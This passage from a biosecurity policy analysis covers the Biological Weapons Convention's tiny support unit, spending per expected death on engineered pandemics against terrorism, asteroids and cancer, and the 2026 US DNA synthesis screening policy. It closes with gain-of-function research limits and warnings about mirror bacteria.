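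The group's last planned session opened on December 7, 2026. In a message to the session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe "from which the world might never recover," and that the treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If this session fails, the next opportunity is the review conference in 2027.

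In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust." More than fourteen months later, the treaty had no such system. Software could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and flag contradictions far more cheaply than inspectors could. But it could use only data that was public or that governments chose to supply, and nobody could resolve a contradiction without the right to visit the site. Rival governments would also argue about who built the system. The US government had little capacity to work through these problems, since the White House pandemic office had lost its last staff three months before the speech.

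### The support unit and the inspectorates

The convention's permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which organizes meetings, collects declarations and helps countries write laws. The 2022 review conference approved a fourth post, in addition to the three that Yassif and colleagues counted. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons have far larger organizations. The figures here for those organizations are rounded and date from the mid-2020s.

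| Organization | Staff | Yearly budget | Inspects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | 3 to 4 | $1.5 million | No |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | About 500 | About €80 million | Yes |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | About 2,500 | Over €400 million, of which about €150 million is for nuclear safeguards | Yes |

The chemical weapons organization has roughly sixty times the support unit's budget, and nuclear safeguards alone receive more than a hundred times as much as the unit. The comparison is a little unfair to the governments involved, because the chemical organization has spent much of its money over the years monitoring states as they destroyed declared stockpiles. No member has an acknowledged biological arsenal to destroy, and a biological office with no legal right to inspect could not use €80 million well.

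However, the unit is too small even for the work it already has. Four people cannot check more than a hundred declarations for contradictions, follow fast-moving science and help dozens of countries draft laws. Doubling the unit's budget would cost the members together $1.5 million a year, less than a third of what Britain alone spent on threat reduction abroad. Cost does not easily explain why governments have left this undone for decades. Some members prefer a weak office, and others hold back small improvements in the hope of winning larger ones.

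### The Pandemic Agreement and the Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Agreement was the main diplomatic response to COVID-19. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, after 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States took no part in the vote and left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

Under the agreement's central exchange, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their production of vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators left the details to an annex, which countries must adopt before they can sign the agreement, but missed its May 2026 deadline. As of September, an eighth round of talks had made progress but not finished the annex, according to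 WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). Once countries adopt the annex, 60 must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

In an engineered pandemic, the agreement would help mainly after the pathogen had begun to spread. Vaccine designers need the genetic sequence before they can start, and a country that expects some of the vaccine has more reason to hand over the sequence early. The agreement also calls for members to improve laboratory safety, but only in general terms and without outside checks.

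The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for surveillance, laboratories and trained staff in low- and middle-income countries. By the end of 2024 it had awarded about $885 million, or about $440 million for each year in which it made grants. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics, so the fund has covered about 4 percent of the need. Its grants help against a pathogen of any origin, because an outbreak that starts where nobody can test for it may reach other continents before anyone identifies it.

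### The worldwide total

80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the world spends $130 billion a year on disease outbreaks of every kind. The broadest count of American spending, $27 billion in 2026, is about a fifth of that, and British and EU programs add about $3 billion. Most of the total is therefore probably ordinary disease control, and a country could increase its contribution by treating more malaria.

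Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, estimates that less than 2 percent of government health-security spending is relevant to preventing catastrophic biological events. If that share held for the whole $130 billion, it would come to at most $2.6 billion a year, or about 32 cents per person. Lewis's estimate of $1 billion is below that. Founders Pledge and 80,000 Hours both want more people and money to go into the field. The 2 percent may also not hold for outbreak spending beyond health security. But even if the true share were five times as large, about nine-tenths of the money would still go to other kinds of disease outbreak.

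## How biodefense spending compares with spending on other risks

The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defense, more than $40 billion of it on missile defense, and perhaps $0.3 billion on measures aimed at the worst engineered pandemics. Because these risks differ so much in size, a fairer comparison is spending per expected U.S. death. By that measure, the government spends far less on engineered pandemics than on terrorism and, under most assumptions, less than on asteroids. Comparisons with nuclear forces and cancer research are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

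### The budgets side by side

The defense figures below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026), which draws on official budget documents. Counterterrorism has no current official total, so the table uses an estimate from Mueller and Stewart's *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). They put domestic spending at $25 billion a year before the September 11 attacks and found that it rose by $75 billion over the following decade. The figures for disaster relief, cancer research, asteroid defense and AI evaluation are rounded and date from the mid-2020s.

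| Budget | Billions of dollars a year | Basis | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All national defense | about 1,000 | 2026, enacted | The Pentagon, nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department and smaller items |
| Counterterrorism | about 100 | About 2010, in 2010 dollars | Federal homeland security, part of intelligence, and state and local security, but not wars abroad |
| Nuclear forces | 87 | 2026, requested | Missiles, submarines, bombers, warheads and the weapons laboratories |
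| Missile defense | 43 | 2026, requested | Interceptors, sensors and other means of stopping missiles |
| Biodefense, broadest count | 30 | Before the 2026 request | Everything that helps in a biological emergency, whatever its main purpose |
| Disaster relief | about 20 | Mid-2020s | The federal emergency agency's main fund, without extra money after large disasters |
| Biodefense, official count | 12 | 2022, enacted | The biodefense share of programs in 16 agencies |
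| Cancer research | about 7 | Mid-2020s | The National Cancer Institute, but not treatment |
| Biodefense, narrow count | about 0.3 | Estimate, range 0.1 to 0.6 | Prevention and threat awareness directed at engineered pathogens |
| Asteroid defense | about 0.3 | Mid-2020s | NASA's search for dangerous asteroids and its work on deflecting them |
| AI safety evaluation | about 0.01 | Mid-2020s | The Commerce Department's office for testing advanced AI models |

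Several of these rows overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The defense total includes the nuclear and missile defense budgets, and the counterterrorism estimate includes some of the health department's preparedness work, which is also biodefense.

The nuclear figure depends on what it includes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year, including $129 billion for possible cost overruns. Without the overruns, the average is about $82 billion a year, so the $87 billion in the table is reasonable.

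The broadest count of biodefense funding is in *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs 2026), a report by a former head of the White House pandemic office and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It puts existing funding at $30.3 billion and says the president's request for 2026 would have cut $3.4 billion. The $27 billion that 80,000 Hours gives for 2026 almost certainly comes from subtracting that cut, so it describes a proposal. Congress rejected the cuts in the parts of the budget that are easiest to check. According to the operating plan that ASPR (2026) issued in April, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, Project BioShield and pandemic influenza together received $2.2 billion, compared with about $1.8 billion requested, and the national stockpile received $1.0 billion, compared with $750 million requested. The current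 broad total is probably closer to $30 billion than to $27 billion.

The same plan includes $10 million for "Disease X", the name health agencies use for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious epidemic. The amount was the same in 2025 and 2026. Other programs also help against unknown pathogens, but this is the closest thing to an official budget line for the danger. It is about as large as the budget for testing AI models and one hundredth of what the government spends on the stockpile.

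### From a forecast to deaths per year

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 1 percent of humanity by 2100, and biorisk experts gave 10.25 percent. One percent of the American population is about 3.4 million people. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, the expected toll would be 136,000 to 350,000 American deaths over the 78 years from 2022, or roughly 1,750 to 4,500 a year.

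The assumption of equal death rates looks reasonable, since American wealth did not keep the country's COVID-19 death rate below the world's. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite more than 1.2 million confirmed American deaths. That is about 0.35 percent of the population, slightly above the worldwide rate of excess deaths.

The toll would be zero in nearly every year and millions in one or two, but the average is still useful for comparing a rare danger with a steady one. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so the expected annual toll of engineered pandemics is 4 to 11 percent of the toll from traffic.

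The estimate is a minimum, because it treats every qualifying pandemic as if it killed exactly 1 percent of people. The tournament's less reliable survey also asked about a pathogen that kills at least 10 percent, and the answers were 0.8 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for experts. Any such pandemic would kill at least another 9 percent of the population beyond the 1 percent already counted. For superforecasters, the expected share of the population killed by 2100 is then:

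(0.04 × 1 percent) + (0.008 × 9 percent) = 0.112 percent

The superforecasters' answers work out to about 4,900 American deaths a year, and the experts' to about 16,000. Adding the chance of extinction barely changes the superforecasters' figure but raises the experts' to about 55,000, and most of that increase depends on the answers of seven people.

### Terrorism, asteroids and cancer

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, evaluate counterterrorism with four quantities: the cost of a security measure, the loss from a successful attack, the likelihood of an attack and the share of the risk that the measure removes. Since nobody knows the likelihood, they work backward. They ask how many attacks a year would have to be coming, without any protection, for the spending to pay for itself:

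attacks needed = cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart value the losses from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing at $500 million, including lost business, and those from September 11 at $200 billion. They generously assume that the additional $75 billion a year removes half of all risk. The increase would then be justified only if, without it, terrorists would carry out at least 300 attacks like Boston every year, or three like September 11 every four years. They judge both numbers implausible and conclude that the increase was probably too large.

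In the twelve years after September 11, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States, or about 1.6 a year. Dividing annual counterterrorism spending of $100 billion by 1.6 gives more than $60 billion per death, but that is unfair to the agencies, since their work presumably prevented some attacks. Including September 11 itself and later attacks, such as the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando, raises the average to about 125 deaths a year and lowers the spending to about $800 million per death.

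A later calculation by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, divides the extra $75 billion by the value of a statistical life. To justify the spending at $15 million per life, the highest value Cato considered, it would have to save 5,000 lives every year, more than one and a half times the toll of September 11.

Asteroids kill almost nobody, but a very large one could kill billions. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, put the long-run average at about 90 deaths a year worldwide, or some four Americans. NASA's $0.3 billion therefore comes to about $75 million per expected American death. The expected toll is probably lower now, because astronomers have found most of the largest nearby asteroids and none is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. The government paid for that search, so asteroid defense is one of the few programs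 that have measurably reduced uncertainty about a catastrophe.

Cancer, at the other end, kills about 620,000 Americans a year, and the $7 billion for the National Cancer Institute comes to about $11,000 per death.

### How the ranking changes

Spending per expected death from an engineered pandemic depends on the budget and forecast used. The table uses the narrow and broad counts of biodefense spending. Its lowest forecast is 0.01 percent a year, which a skeptic could defend by extrapolating from past terrorist attacks. Its highest is based on figures from Metaculus, an online forecasting community, which Shulman and Thornley combine into a 7.6 percent chance that an engineered pathogen reduces the human population by at least 10 percent by 2100.

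| Forecast | Expected US deaths a year | Narrow count, $0.3 billion | Broad count, $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 340 | $900,000 | $88 million |
| Superforecasters, 1 percent threshold | 1,750 | $170,000 | $17 million |
| Experts, 1 percent threshold | 4,500 | $67,000 | $6.7 million |
| Experts, both thresholds | 16,000 | $19,000 | $1.9 million |
| Metaculus, 10 percent threshold | 34,000 | $9,000 | $0.9 million |

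The choice of budget changes every result a hundredfold, and the choice of forecast changes it by a similar factor. Under most combinations, terrorism gets the most spending per expected death, followed by asteroids, engineered pandemics and cancer research. However, engineered pandemics get more than asteroids under the broad budget count and the skeptic's forecast, and less than cancer research under the narrow count and the Metaculus forecast.

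Much of the disagreement over whether the country neglects engineered pandemics comes from people using different spending figures. Someone who quotes $30 billion can reasonably say that the government already spends millions of dollars per expected death, while someone who quotes $0.3 billion can answer that it spends less than the price of a house for each one.

The broad column overstates spending per expected death because it divides money meant for every kind of outbreak by the deaths from only one kind. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have struck about once a century, which averages 12,000 American deaths a year. The tournament's forecasts add 1,600 to 3,500 for natural pathogens that kill over 1 percent of humanity and 1,750 to 4,500 for engineered ones. Pandemics of all kinds therefore account for roughly 15,000 to 20,000 expected deaths a year, and the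 broad budget comes to between $1.5 million and $2 million per death, still less than a thirtieth of the asteroid figure.

Mueller and Stewart's approach gives a similar answer. With each life valued at $15 million, a $30 billion budget has to save 2,000 people a year to be justified. If its only purpose were to address engineered pandemics, it would have to prevent between 44 percent and all of the expected deaths, which no one could guarantee. It would have to prevent only 10 to 13 percent of expected deaths from pandemics of every kind. Ordinary preparedness therefore justifies most of the broad budget.

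### Why defense and nuclear forces do not fit

Armies prevent deaths mainly by deterring wars, and nobody can count the deaths avoided this way. The expected deaths in these calculations are those that remain with the protection in place. A country with perfect defenses would therefore have no expected deaths to divide its spending by, and that spending would look extremely wasteful.

Mueller and Stewart allow for this by assuming that all counterterrorism measures, including those in place before 2001 and the public's vigilance, remove 95 percent of the risk. On that assumption, 1.6 deaths a year would have been about 32 without them. The adjustment makes little difference to the conclusion about terrorism, but it could entirely change the conclusion about war, since a conflict between great powers might kill millions.

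Superforecasters in the tournament gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, five times the chance they gave an engineered pathogen. If Americans died at the same rate as people elsewhere, that would be about 17,000 expected American deaths a year, and the $87 billion for nuclear forces comes to $5 million per expected death. For an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, biodefense receives about $86,000 per expected death on the narrow count of spending and $8.6 million on the broad one. Biodefense therefore receives less per expected death than nuclear forces on the narrow count and more on the broad one.

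Biodefense spending is hard to compare with spending on nuclear forces, which could lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. Nuclear forces may prevent a war by deterring an enemy, but a war fought with them would be the catastrophe, and specialists disagree about whether spending more on them makes it less likely. Vaccines and DNA screening have less of this problem, though some research on dangerous pathogens has it too.

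The forecasts are also evidence against the view that biology is an unusually large and neglected threat. Williams reports that superforecasters and experts both considered biological risk less likely to cause a catastrophe than nuclear weapons or AI. The $10 million for testing AI models is smaller relative to the forecast risk than any count of biodefense spending. It comes to about $1,100 per expected death, based on the superforecasters' 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. This understates the real effort because AI companies do much of their own testing, but biodefense counts also understate it because drug companies do much of their own work on vaccines.

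### Averages and the next dollar

Low average spending per death does not prove that more money would help. A government should add money where the next dollar does the most good, and the average only measures current spending relative to the risk. Cancer research receives only $11,000 per death, but an extra billion might buy little if scientists lacked promising ideas or trained staff. Average spending on engineered pandemics could be low because officials have overlooked cheap measures, or because few good measures exist.

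Mueller and Stewart cite a study of security in shopping centers. The cheapest measure, having people report suspicious packages, reduced the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances was expensive and inconvenient and reduced it by only 15 percent. A mall with no security measures would gain a great deal from its first few dollars but little from a large additional budget once it had reporting in place. Mueller and Stewart also find that hardened cockpit doors appear to be worth their cost, though they think the total increase in counterterrorism spending was not.

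Evaluating individual measures is harder than comparing total spending, and governments often skip it. In 2010 a National Research Council committee praised the Department of Homeland Security's methods for natural hazards as "near state of the art" but found no adequate methods behind its counterterrorism decisions. The Cato Institute wrote in 2022 that this had not changed. A department can therefore analyze one risk well and another poorly, and fear rather than evidence may drive its spending on the second.

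Disaster relief mostly pays for recovery, such as rebuilding after a hurricane, so its $20 billion is not comparable with money for preventing an attack. The country's spending on flood defenses and stronger buildings would be a fairer comparison for biodefense.

### Money that helps without the label

Hospitals, vaccine research and ordinary public health would all matter in an engineered pandemic, but counts of biodefense spending leave out most of the money spent on them. A CDC budget table lists $6.1 billion in 2026 for the federal program that buys vaccines for children. The American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page* (2021), which its advocacy staff updated in May 2026, lists $6.5 billion for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

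In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, Mauroni, an American specialist in defense against weapons of mass destruction, argues that "biodefense" lumps together five separate jobs: preventing natural disease, responding to bioterrorism, protecting soldiers, keeping laboratories safe, and guarding farms and food. Different agencies and congressional committees handle each one. Mauroni thinks public health advocates use the military term to attract money, and points out that health already takes about a quarter of federal spending and that chronic diseases kill far more Americans than infections do.

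Mauroni is right that a single total for all five jobs is misleading, which is a reason to use the narrow count for engineered pandemics. His point about chronic disease is weaker because it relies on yearly mortality tables, and last year's deaths don't show the risk of an event that might kill millions in one year out of a thousand. The 2019 tables, for example, would have given no reason to prepare for COVID-19.

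General health spending helps less against the worst pandemics than its size suggests. Hospitals can help only while they have enough beds and nurses, and a pathogen that killed 1 percent of the population would overwhelm most of them within weeks. Laboratories, factories and trained scientists would remain more useful because they can switch to working on a new problem. Counting a tenth of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' budget as relevant to an engineered virus would add $650 million to the narrow count, tripling it to only about $1 billion.

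Other risks also have unlabeled spending. Mueller and Stewart's total for homeland security leaves out about $10 billion a year in costs to private companies and nearly $50 billion in other costs, including passengers' time in airport security lines. Their *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) also counts 2,300 lives lost by the end of 2003 because of people's fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening. Cancer patients and their insurers pay far more for treatment than the government pays for research. Including unlabeled spending for every risk would raise all the figures, and cancer's the most. The comparison between engineered pandemics and cancer research therefore does not hold up, even before accounting for the forecasts that reverse it.

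### Comparisons that hold up

Counterterrorism spending per expected death remains higher than biodefense spending even assuming a high risk of nuclear terrorism. The case for worrying about pandemics rests on small probabilities of enormous harm, so a fair comparison should include such risks from terrorism too. Mueller and Stewart estimate that an atomic bomb at Grand Central Station in New York could cost $5 trillion, though they think the likelihood is very small. If, without protection, there were a 1 percent chance every year of terrorists setting off such a bomb and killing 500,000 people, that would add 5,000 expected deaths a year. Counterterrorism spending would then fall to about $20 million per expected death, which is still more than a hundred times the narrow biodefense figure based on the superforecasters' estimate and slightly above the broad one.

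The comparison with asteroids holds for any narrow count of biodefense spending. Even using the skeptic's estimate of 340 deaths a year, and counting $2 billion to allow for vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, the government spends about $6 million per expected death, less than a tenth of the figure for asteroids. The asteroid program is small and has done its job well, so it makes more sense to give engineered pandemics an equally methodical effort than to cut NASA's funding.

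Comparing changes within a single year's budget request doesn't require estimating the probability of each risk. The 2027 request would almost double missile defense funding, from $43.3 billion to $85.8 billion. The White House's *Department of War* budget chapter puts total defense funding at $1.5 trillion, including $350 billion that needs a separate act of Congress. About $18 billion of the missile defense money is for Golden Dome, a planned shield for the whole country, and most of that also depends on the separate act, according to Federal News Network's *White House seeks $17.5 billion for Golden Dome* (2026). Congress may well provide less than requested.

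The same request would cut ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, by $355 million, to $3.3 billion. According to the American Society for Microbiology, the request would also cut the allergy and infectious disease institute from $6.5 billion to $4.75 billion and the CDC's preparedness and response work from $913 million to $489 million. Funding for the CDC's program for emerging and animal-borne infections would rise from $781 million to $928 million.

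The health agencies estimate a $33.5 billion shortfall for medical countermeasures from 2027 to 2029, CIDRAP reports. That is about $11 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the $42.5 billion one-year increase the president requested for missile defense. The agencies' estimate is probably too high, and missile defense may also prevent a catastrophe. But a government that can propose that much more for one unlikely disaster has money to prepare for another, so its low spending on engineered pandemics reflects its priorities more than its means.

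## Low-cost precautions and how far governments have adopted them

Some precautions against an engineered pandemic cost so little that tight budgets cannot explain why governments fail to adopt them. Four are already the subject of laws, official policies or formal appeals from scientists: screening orders for synthetic DNA, limiting research that makes pathogens more dangerous, not building mirror bacteria, and requiring AI developers to guard against biological misuse. Governments have gone only part of the way on each. American screening rules apply only to recipients of federal money, the AI laws cover only the largest developers, and no country appears to have legislated on mirror bacteria.

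### How synthesis screening works and what it costs

Most laboratories that need a gene send its sequence, a string of genetic letters, to a company that makes and ships the DNA. Some buy a benchtop synthesizer, which prints DNA on site. Screening adds two checks, described in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). Software compares the order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, staff search publications, patents and institutional records for evidence that the customer has a legitimate need, and they may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. A person then decides whether to ship the order, ask for more information or refuse.

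Most customers who order pathogen DNA have a legitimate reason, such as developing a vaccine or a diagnostic test, so staff spend most of their time clearing innocent people. Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate that, averaged over all gene-length orders, the sequence check costs £0.10 and the customer check £0.95. A supplier with 100,000 such orders a year would therefore spend about £105,000 on the two checks. For an order that the software flags, the customer check costs £73. The 2024 article *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* puts the share of flagged orders at about 5 percent. At that share, customer checks would average £3.65 per order, so the British estimate is probably based on fewer flags.

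Automation could cut the cost of checking customers. Acelas and colleagues had five language models gather the information needed to check 41 researchers. The best model made the right judgement 90.2 percent of the time, against 89.0 percent for two human experts. It cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04, including the time of the person who made the final decision. The experts co-authored the study, and every researcher in the sample had some public record. Real customers include students and technicians who have none, so the savings may be smaller in practice. People at little-known institutions, many of them in poorer countries, could also wait longer for their orders.

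Suppliers disagree about how burdensome screening is. In the interviews reported in *Screening State of Play* (2024), three established companies thought their procedures were not too costly, while the others noticed the expense but often considered it reasonable given the danger. Seven companies passed at least part of the cost of screening or export paperwork on to customers. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, most commenters on the federal guidance did not consider it an undue burden, and many named expert review of false alarms as the largest expense. Small suppliers have the strongest complaint because they have thinner margins and fewer experts.

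### From voluntary guidance to the 2026 policy

Concern about synthetic DNA began with scientists making poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. In 2006 a British newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order adequately, and the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended focusing precautions on orders for synthetic DNA. Several suppliers started screening orders in the late 2000s and formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol. The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010 and did not finish revising it until 2023.

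The first binding rule came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that required anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. It put the duty on buyers because the government can attach conditions to its grants without a new law. That November the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave contracting officers a clause for adding the requirement to contracts. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on April 26, 2025, and a stricter second stage in October 2026.

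Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. On May 5, nine days after the first stage was due to start, he signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed that deadline. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) described the path forward for screening in the meantime as uncertain.

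The White House published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. The fullest account of it is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against weapons of mass destruction. Researchers with federal life sciences money may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers. To win approval, a supplier has to do four things:

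- send the orders that the policy covers through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- confirm who its customers are
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep its records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized.

The important change from 2024 is that NIST will now test both screeners and suppliers, whereas suppliers used to vouch for themselves. NIST will also write the standards and maintain the list of worrying sequences. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from a company that trains researchers in compliance, adds that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.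 The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control their own purchasing.

The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. The timetable depends on NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding," and the policy provides no dedicated money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but said it was unclear whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. If NIST falls behind, suppliers will have no verified screener to use, and agencies will have to postpone the rule or leave researchers with nobody to buy from.

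H.R. 3029, a House bill on screening standards, would authorize $5 million a year for NIST's work from 2026 to 2030, according to the text on Congress.wiki. That is half of what the health department sets aside for "Disease X". The bill would only permit the spending, and the money would come from NIST's existing laboratory budget unless Congress appropriated more.

### Who the policy leaves out

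Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are not covered. The law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded entities. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put American buyers at 30 to 40 percent of the world market. Multiplying the two gives federally funded American buyers 22 to 30 percent of the world's purchases. Their true share is probably lower, because the first estimate counts customers rather than how much they buy, and drug companies are among the largest buyers.

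The rule may lead to more screening than it requires. A supplier that already screens its university customers might find it simpler to screen everyone, and foreign companies that sell to American universities must also qualify. But nothing requires suppliers to screen their private customers, and a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to start. For benchtop machines, the policy covers only new sales. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or trade in older machines but does not require them to.

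Closing these gaps requires legislation from Congress. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen, and would set up audits and tests. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026).

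Unusually, industry supports mandatory screening. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, two large American biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers in an open letter for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, cited the letter three weeks later when he wrote to the White House science office.

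Some of this support comes from self-interest, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Suppliers that screen orders currently compete against companies that save money by not screening, and a universal rule would end that disadvantage. Mehta and Hopkins, who favor a mandate, warn that large suppliers could dominate the market because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily. They suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small company can buy the checks instead of building its own system. The AI companies also benefit, since a law on DNA suppliers would place the duty on those suppliers rather than on them.

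Wang reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but expects it to add greatly to the work of universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. At $5 million a year for NIST and about a pound an order for suppliers, screening hardly competes with those programs for funds, which weakens her objection.

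### Screening rules elsewhere

| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Issued, in full force October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | Every supplier that sells to American customers | Before Congress |
| California | 2022 law on buying synthetic genes | The state's public universities | In force |
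| United Kingdom | 2024 screening guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled in parliament |

The European proposal is the strictest. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would have to audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. New Zealand's bill would also cover the private sector, but it stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening. Britain's guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023 and carries no penalties.

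China and India have large markets but no screening rules. Two big Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have still joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen. Mehta and Hopkins think that access to American customers will spread screening faster than a treaty would, and estimate that a law covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. They may be right about companies that want to export, but a supplier with only domestic customers would not have that incentive.

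### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The dispute over dangerous research became public in 2011, when news broke that two laboratories had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread among ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. Its defenders say it shows which natural strains to watch and helps scientists prepare vaccines. Critics say a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

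In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for such experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review risky proposals, but only a handful of projects ever reached the panel. A broader policy followed in May 2024, and universities had a year to prepare for it. The University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products* lists the university's own policy on such research as effective from May 1, 2025. In his order four days later, Trump told the science office to replace the federal policy.

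The order, which also covered DNA screening, went further than Biden's rules. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries of concern, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended such federally funded research in the United States until a new policy was ready, and introduced the five-year funding ban that the DNA policy later adopted.

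Microbiologists objected mainly to the order's definition of the research it covered. It included any research that makes an infectious agent more harmful or more contagious, and ordinary studies of how drugs and vaccines fail can fit that description. In the summer of 2025 the National Institutes of Health halted dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Limits like these cost the Treasury almost nothing, but laboratories have to pay for idle staff and equipment, and patients suffer if a treatment arrives later. The replacement policy did not come until July 2026, so researchers spent more than a year without knowing which experiments the government would allow.

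A rule that stops only the few experiments that could produce a new pandemic strain is easier to defend than a broad one. If the chance that a research accident starts a pandemic is anywhere near Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, stopping those experiments is worth the lost knowledge. That reasoning doesn't extend to most tuberculosis research, because the bacterium already infects people everywhere and the altered strains rarely add much to the danger.

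Conditions on federal grants do not apply to research done without them, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates is 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States. The 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research, including proposals for legislation, within 180 days. Congress has not passed a law on this research.

### Mirror bacteria

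Many of the molecules of life, including proteins and DNA, can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had once hoped to build mirror cells, warned in *Science* that the immune defenses of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize such a microbe, which could then spread widely and kill on an enormous scale. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be dangerous.

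The scientists' request not to create mirror life is probably the cheapest precaution available, because hardly anyone is trying to create it. The scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away, and they did not ask for limits on mirror-image molecules, some of which may make long-lasting drugs.

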